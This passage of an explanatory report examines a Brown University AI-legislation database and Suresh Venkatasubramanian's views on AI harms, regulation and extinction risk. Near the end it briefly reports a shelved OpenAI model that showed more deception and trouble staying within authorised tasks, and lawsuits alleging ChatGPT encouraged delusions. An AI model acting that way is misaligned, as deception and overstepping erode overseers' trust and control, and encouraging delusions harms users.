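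To find out what the bills were about, Pham and colleagues used topic modelling. The software looks for words that tend to turn up in the same documents, and treats each such group of words as a topic. One group, for instance, included "sexual", "child", "image" and "offense". It then estimates how much of each bill belongs to each topic. The software produced 12 topics, and the team put a bill in every topic to which it belonged with a probability of at least 25%. That left out 45 bills. The team then merged the topics by hand into seven clusters:

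| Cluster | Bills | Share from states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic content and generative AI | 542 | 92% |
| AI task forces | 531 | 77% |
| Education | 335 | 83% |
| Consumer protection and system regulation | 319 | 90% |
| Health | 189 | 90% |
| Law enforcement | 144 | 92% |
| Social media safety | 106 | 91% |

The numbers add up to more than 1,804 because a bill can be in several clusters. Roughly 30% of the bills were in the second cluster, which is about setting up groups to study AI rather than regulating it.

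The analysis includes some bills that have little to do with AI. One example under education is a Texas resolution congratulating a high school team on winning an agricultural debate contest. All five examples for one of the two health topics are Virginia bills about hospitals or nursing homes, including one on abortion. They were probably included because bills reprint the sections of law they amend, and Virginia's hospital rules mention AI assistants. The two largest clusters are far enough ahead that a few dozen irrelevant bills would not change their ranking, but the count for health could be far off.

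### Looking for copied bills

A model bill is template legislation that a company or group writes for legislators to adapt. Pham and colleagues looked for traces of three such bills. The human resources company Workday reportedly wrote and promoted one of them, which the news outlet The Record obtained and made public in March 2024. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law published another, the Online Civil Rights Act, in December 2023. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that specialises in model bills, issued the third in August 2024.

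The software split every text into sentences, ignored those under ten words, and scored each pair by how many insertions and deletions would turn one sentence into the other. A score of 80% or more counted as a match. If at least ten sentences of the model bill had a match in a real bill, the team called the two "highly similar".

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
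| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

At most 25 of the 1,804 bills resemble any of the three templates. Even if all 25 were in the consumer protection cluster, they would make up only about 8% of it. A few bills do seem to copy from these templates, though there may be other, unpublished ones.

The team suggests that press coverage and opposition in 2024 may have helped to reduce the number of Workday-like bills. That is possible, but a drop from five bills to one, with the second year only partly over, is weak evidence. A match also doesn't show which text influenced the other. Pham and colleagues admit that the 2023 bills resembling Workday's template may have influenced it. The same may be true of the four 2023 bills that resemble the Lawyers' Committee's template, since that template appeared only in December 2023. A fixed threshold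 of ten sentences also favours long templates, because ten sentences are a smaller share of them. The Lawyers' Committee's template is long, which may explain some of its lead.

To check its results, the team compared them with The Record's earlier investigation, which had linked six state bills to Workday's template. The software identified most of the same bills, but it missed Connecticut's SB 2, which fell below the threshold, and added a bill from Oklahoma.

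Matching sentences can't detect a bill that borrows an idea but rewords it. Another test, based on the 2025 questionnaire, divides the number of questions answered "yes" for both bills by the number answered "yes" for at least one. If a state bill has 20 "yes" answers, a model bill has 30, and they share 15, the overlap is 15 ÷ 35, or 43%. This test would catch a reworded bill, but two bills can also overlap because they address the same problem in the obvious way. Using both tests on the same set of bills would be more convincing.

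### Definitions that go in circles

Pham and colleagues also used software to analyse individual bills. The definitions in a bill often depend on each other, and the team drew these links as a directed graph. Each defined term is a point, and an arrow runs from one term to another if the first term's definition uses the second. A computer can then follow the arrows and report any path that leads back to the term where it started.

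It found such a path in the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a US Senate bill:

1. To "process" means to do something to personal data, such as storing or analysing it.
2. "Personal data" is information that can be linked to a person, but excludes de-identified data.
3. The definition of "de-identified data" relies on the word "process".

The bill's definitions are circular. Whether a company is processing data depends on whether the data is personal, which depends on whether it is de-identified, which depends on what counts as processing. Removing the mention of personal data from the definition of "process" would fix this. The rest of the bill could then use the phrase "process personal data" wherever that is the intended meaning.

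This circular definition looks more like untidy drafting than a loophole. There is a more serious circular definition in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an existing law on credit reports and background checks. The Act defines a consumer report as something that comes from a consumer reporting agency, and defines such an agency partly by its purpose of supplying consumer reports. Data brokers, which collect and sell personal information, have used this to argue that they are not consumer reporting agencies and that some of the law's requirements don't apply to them. The software would flag both definitions the same way, so a lawyer still has to decide which one matters.

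Counting arrows is less informative. The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 defines 60 terms, and the most used is "individual", which appears in 36 other definitions, but a drafter would already know that a privacy bill is about individuals. Counting how many other terms each definition uses is more helpful. "Sensitive covered data" draws on 18, more than any other definition, and a change to any of them could quietly alter what the bill protects.

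The method seems most valuable to people who want a bill to succeed. The ACLU, for example, helped find a fault in the AI Civil Rights Act, which it had endorsed. Wider use would be easier if legislatures published bills in one standard format, as the report recommends. Many bills are now available only as PDFs, so software has to infer where the definitions are.

### Why the centre doesn't grade bills

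AISLE's profiles show what a bill covers but don't grade it, because the centre thinks people might take a grade as support for one proposal over another. "This is not advocacy," Venkatasubramanian told the student newspaper, The Brown Daily Herald, in *Brown researchers launch database breaking down world of AI legislation*.

The *AI Legislation Scorecard* from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, measures a bill's strength against provisions that EPIC thinks any effective AI law should have, including impact assessments, limits on data collection, bans on especially harmful uses and robust enforcement. EPIC calls these minimum standards. AISLE's 2025 questionnaire also covers all four, but only records whether a bill includes them.

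AISLE's neutrality is limited because somebody had to choose its questions. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that value-neutral policy analysis is impossible, because every framework involves choices about what to measure and how to weigh it. They care about whether people can see and contest those choices. Their own tool, from a Harvard-led group, also doesn't endorse or reject bills, but it sorts them by safety, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. A bill on export controls could score highly in that tool and barely register in AISLE.

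AISLE does fairly well by that standard, since anyone can read the 2025 questions and the centre has promised to publish the current ones. The centre is less consistent in describing AISLE's goal. Lazovich, the policy director, told The Brown Daily Herald that the team also wants to think critically about what should be in bills. The Legislation Lab says on its page that the goal is to evaluate "how effective these policies are", which a count of "yes" answers cannot do.

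Three of the four 2025 questions on institutions are about a new body: whether the bill creates one, gives it clear objectives and explains how it will work with existing agencies. A bill that sets up a study group could therefore score 75% on institutions without imposing a duty on anyone, while one that gives an existing regulator the power to fine companies might score zero. Georgia's HB 887, one of the original 23 bills, would prohibit the use of AI in certain decisions about insurance coverage. Although a ban is about as strong as a rule can be, the bill gets only one "yes" under accountability, where many of the questions are about impact assessments that a ban makes unnecessary.

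Low coverage is therefore a poor sign that a bill is weak, since a good chatbot bill, for example, has no reason to mention job retraining. It is likely to become a worse sign as bills get narrower. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, found that legislators in 2026 were moving away from sweeping bills towards narrow ones on subjects such as chatbots, health and algorithmic pricing.

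In *AI-Voyager*, Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions about AI laws and links each answer to the passage behind it. They gave two AI bills to 24 people who knew little about them and asked what they would change. Most replies were about how the bill would work in practice, including what it covered, how licensing and data retention would operate, and who would enforce it. An AISLE profile can show that a bill has a licensing scheme, but not how the scheme would run. The study was small and did not test AISLE, but it suggests that ordinary readers want details a profile leaves out, so they can start with the profile but will also need to read the bill.

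The centre plans to add quick AI-generated insights and comparisons between states. These could cover far more bills than students can, but Carvão and colleagues warn that the results of commercial language models vary with the prompt and the model, and that the models' built-in assumptions are hard to see. The student scores would be a good way to check the AI-generated analysis.

It is unclear whether lawmakers use the portal. At the launch, Lazovich hoped it would "over time" help legislators and their staff see how other states had handled a problem, but there is no public sign yet that anyone has used it to draft or amend a bill. The benefit to students is easier to see. One former member of the team is now a full-time technology policy analyst, another is finishing law school, and 14 of the first group of scorers came back for the summer.

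## What does Venkatasubramanian say about AI harms, extinction risk and regulation?

Venkatasubramanian bases his case for regulation on software that already makes decisions about people, and he has been sceptical of warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. He set out most of these views in 2023, in two statements to US senators and in comments to Politico. AI has become far more capable since then, which greatly affects some of his arguments but hardly changes others.

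### Systems that fail

Venkatasubramanian (2023), in *Hearing on AI*, told the Senate's homeland security committee in March 2023 that machine learning systems are "algorithms for making algorithms". Programmers write a procedure that learns from data and produces a rule, such as one that ranks job applicants or sets an insurance price. Because programmers don't write that rule by hand, nobody knows for sure whether it works or why it gives the answers it does.

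He described five ways such systems fail. Some misinterpret the data they collect. Amazon put AI cameras in delivery vans to judge how safely people drove, and the cameras penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, which cost some of them a bonus. Some systems learn from faulty data, as a health program did when it relied on racially biased records of past spending. Others fail because developers build them with data from one group of people and customers apply them to another. Errors can also grow when a system's output becomes its next input, as in the predictive policing loop he and his colleagues had modelled.

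Opacity, the last item on his list, can hide all the others. A program that awarded benefits changed its criteria without anyone outside noticing. People lost benefits because of data entry errors and other flaws, which were discovered only after someone demanded and received an explanation of the system.

A list of failures can't show how often such systems fail, or whether the people they replaced did any better. But a single bad system can do a great deal of damage. Frueh (2025), in *Improving How State and Local Governments Use AI*, describes how a faulty algorithm and too little human oversight in Michigan led to around 40,000 residents being wrongly accused of unemployment insurance fraud. One careless official would be unlikely to make that many mistakes. This seems enough to justify testing a system before anyone relies on it, as Venkatasubramanian concludes.

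### Surveillance that works

Better software would fix many of those failures. Venkatasubramanian's 2025 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy*, makes a gloomier argument about systems that may do exactly what their owners want. It opens with "Catch and Revoke", a State Department programme that was to use AI to help review the social media posts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for signs of sympathy with terrorism.

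He calls the underlying process a surveillance ratchet because it turns in only one direction. A company that wants to predict something about a person needs data on that person and, because the software learns from patterns, on many other people. It can then sell the data to buyers who want to predict something else. AI therefore creates both demand for data and new reasons to use data already collected.

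In his view, this data soon attracts people who want power over others, whatever it was originally collected for. Investigators have used data from period-tracking apps to pursue people seeking abortions. Immigration officers have used medical and financial information that people gave the government on a promise of privacy. Venkatasubramanian's family disconnected their Amazon Echo because they feared somebody might later misconstrue their loud political discussions.

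The ratchet describes the incentives well, but "only one direction" is too strong, because courts can rule against companies. In one of his own examples, a jury found in August 2025 that Meta had broken California privacy law by recording sensitive health information through the period-tracking app Flo, although Meta already had the data of millions of women by then.

He also rejects the idea that more accurate AI would make surveillance acceptable. A prediction about him, he writes, means that somebody has grouped him with people who behave a certain way on average. This is a fair point about predicting behaviour, but it is less convincing about facial recognition, the example he uses to introduce it, because a face-matching system is meant to identify one particular person. More accurate matching would prevent some wrongful arrests, though it would also make the surveillance more effective.

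Venkatasubramanian admits that he has no good answer to whether any large collection of data is safe when a government can ignore the law. He compares AI to nuclear energy, which people have managed to use only under restrictive, well-designed controls, and he thinks AI needs similarly strict controls.

### Six proposals for Congress

The 2023 testimony was more specific about rules. Venkatasubramanian asked Congress to put six ideas into law, for private companies as well as for government:

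1. Independent testing for safety, effectiveness and discrimination, both before a system goes into use and for as long as it stays there.
2. Clear responsibility for overseeing any system that affects people.
3. A clear account of the risks in each setting, with plans to reduce them.
4. Notice that an algorithm is in use, and reasons for individual decisions.
5. A human alternative where reasonable, and a person to turn to when the system fails.
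6. Compulsory reporting on all of this.

Most of this comes from the Blueprint, but its data privacy principle is missing, which is odd because data collection became central to his 2025 essay. The fifth idea would also need money. In a footnote, he described an identity check for government benefits that failed especially often on people with darker skin. They could ask for a human operator, but often waited on hold for hours.

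He also wanted Congress to fund sociotechnical research, arguing that advocates, journalists and researchers in that field had uncovered all the harms he listed. He may well be right, but he was also asking for money for his own field.

At a Senate forum on innovation in October 2023, Venkatasubramanian addressed the objection that rules slow companies down by describing the town where he grew up. Cars shared the roads with animal carts, there were few lane markings, and traffic moved much more slowly than it would have with lanes. He also said that executives and engineers at many companies had told him they were waiting to see what Washington would do. A company that spends money on fairness can lose to a competitor that doesn't, and a rule that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage.

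His other evidence was that work on AI's problems had produced useful inventions. For example, scientists have used tools for explaining an AI system's predictions to find new patterns in cosmology and chemistry. This shows that research into fairness and explanation can be useful in other fields, but not that legal duties would have the same effect. The road story is only an analogy. His argument about competitors is his best, though it works only if the rules are clear and a regulator enforces them on everybody.

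He insisted that companies should show their work to an independent authority rather than "self-evaluate". He said makers of cars, planes, drugs and food already show theirs without losing their trade secrets.

### Compulsory tests and open access

At the same forum, Venkatasubramanian opposed restricting who may build or use the most powerful AI. He argued that without such limits more people would contribute ideas, real competition would improve the technology, and systems would become safer because anyone could stress-test them. He asked Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act, which would set up a national computing resource for researchers who can't afford the computing power that large companies have.

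This fits the comparison to drugs and aircraft if the law requires products to be tested and mostly leaves inventors alone. Anybody may design a drug but not sell it untested. Likewise, a student could write a hiring program at home, but an employer could not use it on applicants until somebody independent had tested it. Venkatasubramanian's six proposals are mainly about deployment, so he probably has this in mind.

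Drug trials cost so much that small companies often need a large partner to finish them, and compulsory AI testing could favour large companies in the same way. This is Venkatasubramanian's main objection to licensing. Public funding for tests would help, as would lighter tests for less risky systems.

Open release is harder to reconcile with his comparison. A manufacturer can recall a drug, and a regulator can ground an aircraft, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A useful safety test would therefore have to come before release, and passing it would amount to permission to publish. His security argument comes from ordinary software, where the maker can send users a fix. He cited a 2023 exercise at DEF CON, a hackers' convention, in which members of the public tried to make chatbots misbehave. That exercise is a good argument for letting outsiders test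 models, but a company can allow that without releasing them openly.

The nuclear comparison in his 2025 essay fits worst of all with his 2023 position. Governments decide who may hold enriched uranium or run a reactor, and he opposed that sort of limit for AI in 2023. He may have meant the comparison to cover only surveillance and data, the essay's subject. But he wrote about "AI development" in general, so either his views had hardened or the comparison goes further than he intended.

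### Advice to states and cities

With little sign of a federal law along these lines, much of his later policy work has been at the state and local level. He co-wrote the National Academies' *Strategies for Integrating AI into State and Local Government Decision Making* (2025), a short guide for officials, with three others. It recommends that officials start from a defined problem, map how staff do the work now, and record a baseline before deployment so that they can tell whether the system improved anything. It also recommends evaluating the system's effects on people as well as the model's accuracy, and calls for a way to shut a system down and for oversight bodies with enforcement powers.

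It mainly adds a sliding scale to his earlier proposals. High-impact systems would get legal and ethical vetting, while low-risk tools and products from small businesses would go through an easier process. This partly addresses the concern that testing favours large companies, but the concern remains for a small company whose product decides who gets benefits.

Frueh reported that at a webinar on the guide, Venkatasubramanian said officials should treat many AI systems as "potentially useful and quite often unreliable". He warned against hype about both AI's promise and its dangers. He told agencies not to start by asking, "How can we bring AI to this?", and urged them to experiment in a sandbox, a closed setting where mistakes don't reach the public.

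Like the Blueprint, the guide is only advice. But governments have some power as customers. The city of San José had trouble getting AI vendors to disclose their training data and accuracy, so in November 2023 it founded a coalition of public agencies to demand more disclosure. The coalition now has over 850 members and shares model contracts. This approach needs no new law, but it doesn't help people whose landlord or employer uses the software.

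The centre has also tried to inform state laws directly. CNTR says it testified in the academic year 2025–26 on AI bills in Rhode Island, Maryland, Colorado and Connecticut, and to a working group of legislators from several states, but doesn't say who spoke or what they recommended. In February 2025, Maryland senators heard evidence on a bill about high-risk AI. The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2025) lists Venkatasubramanian as "INFO", for information only. The witness from EPIC supported the bill with amendments, and several industry groups opposed it. His neutral listing matches the centre's refusal to grade bills, though his statements to Congress were open advocacy.

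State rules can be fragile, as Colorado's experience shows. In 2024 it passed the first state law of its kind on the use of AI in important decisions about jobs, housing, health care and other necessities, which is close to what the Blueprint called for. Two years later the legislature voted to repeal significant parts of the law and delay the rest again, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The delay also means the law can't yet provide evidence on whether such rules help or hurt innovation.

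Venkatasubramanian belongs to an AI policy working group coordinated by Alondra Nelson's research lab, and has co-written its briefs on subjects including open-source AI and international governance. He does not appear to have commented publicly in 2026 on whether federal law should override state AI laws, or on the bills in Congress about the most advanced models.

### His doubts about extinction risk

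Existential risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In his March 2023 testimony, Venkatasubramanian denied that AI systems were "about to bring about the downfall of humanity". His only argument was a comparison with earlier technologies that had needed guardrails. The words "about to" leave open whether he thought the danger was impossible or only distant.

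That October, Politico reported on Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. According to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), which summarised the report, the foundation was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Venkatasubramanian told Politico that there was a push to make long-term risk "the only thing we should care about", and caricatured the reasoning as "Terminator, blah blah blah". He then asked what the claims were based on, how likely they were to come true and how certain anyone could be.

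Those are good questions, but the caricature was unfair. People worried about extinction had already written at length about all three, and some were leading researchers in the field. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sceptics' better point was that most of this writing was argument with few measurements to support it, and that estimates of when such AI might arrive varied enormously, while harms like the lost benefits had already happened.

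Critics also told Politico that long-term risks could distract Congress, which passes few technology laws, from more immediate rules on companies. That is plausible, but the two agendas overlap more than the dispute suggests. Independent testing before release, clear responsibility and compulsory reporting would also be useful to people worried about dangerous future models. The two sides disagree more about which systems to test first and who should pay for the testing.

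Politico's main complaint was about the money. Lazzaro described the foundation's influence as covert and stressed its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that new rules would affect. Each of the three senators leading on AI under Chuck Schumer had one of the fellows working on AI or a related issue. A week later, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several new, well-funded groups had links to effective altruism, a movement that treats preventing an AI catastrophe as a priority.

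The arrangement was legal, since a 1970 law lets non-profits pay for fellows in government, and it is common. The Ford and MacArthur foundations paid for Brown faculty time at OSTP, very probably Venkatasubramanian's own. The Future of Life Institute, best known for its 2023 call to pause the training of the largest AI models, supported his Bulletin essay. Open Philanthropy's company ties make its conflict of interest more serious, and it seems reasonable to ask every funder for disclosure, but these funding ties are not evidence for or against the risk itself.

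His objection is strongest on licensing. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy had argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and help start-ups and independent researchers, whose less dangerous systems would be exempt. Venkatasubramanian and other experts disagreed. He said the message to lawmakers from groups close to Open Philanthropy was "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you." In his view, any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would give today's leading companies the advantage.

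Both can be right at different stages of a company's growth. A licence that applies only to the most powerful models costs a small company nothing while it stays small. If it tries to catch up, it will reach the threshold and have to pay for lawyers and safety staff that its richer rivals already have. The rule would protect the leaders mainly from serious challengers. Whether it is worth having despite this depends on the evidence about how dangerous the models are.

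### The same views in late 2026

In July 2025, Venkatasubramanian still thought many fears about AI were overblown, according to Brown University's summary of his views in the video interview *Brown computer scientist on generative AI’s opportunities, threats*. The fears listed included AI taking over the planet. He said that AI might replace people whose work needs only "B-minus / C-plus answers", but was unlikely to replace those whose jobs required creativity, thinking or experience.

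He was careful to limit this to the systems of the time, and the best ones can now do work that no C-plus student could. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in September 2026, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. His advice that governments should expect unreliable systems holds up better, since a model can solve a hard math problem and still give a benefits applicant the wrong answer.

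Greater ability doesn't by itself make AI dangerous, so a model that OpenAI shelved the same month is more relevant to his question about evidence. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is a long way from extinction, but people who worry about losing control of AI had predicted this kind of behaviour, and developers can now measure it.

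In the interview Venkatasubramanian also said of AI, "It's not alive. It's not conscious. It's us." That doesn't answer the worry, because a system can deceive its users or exceed its instructions without being conscious. But the shelved model supports his view on self-evaluation, because OpenAI ran the tests and decided what to do about the results, and the public had to rely on the company for both. The case also shows a gap in rules that begin at deployment, since developers can run a model inside the company long before anyone outside uses it.

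The present-day harms he wanted Congress to focus on have also become more visible. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe even though it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users, and the courts have not yet ruled. If the allegations are true, they support his demand for independent testing before release, although they concern private conversations more than the decisions about jobs, loans and bail that he usually discusses.

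He appears to have made no public statement about extinction risk since July 2025, so it is unknown whether any of this has changed his mind.
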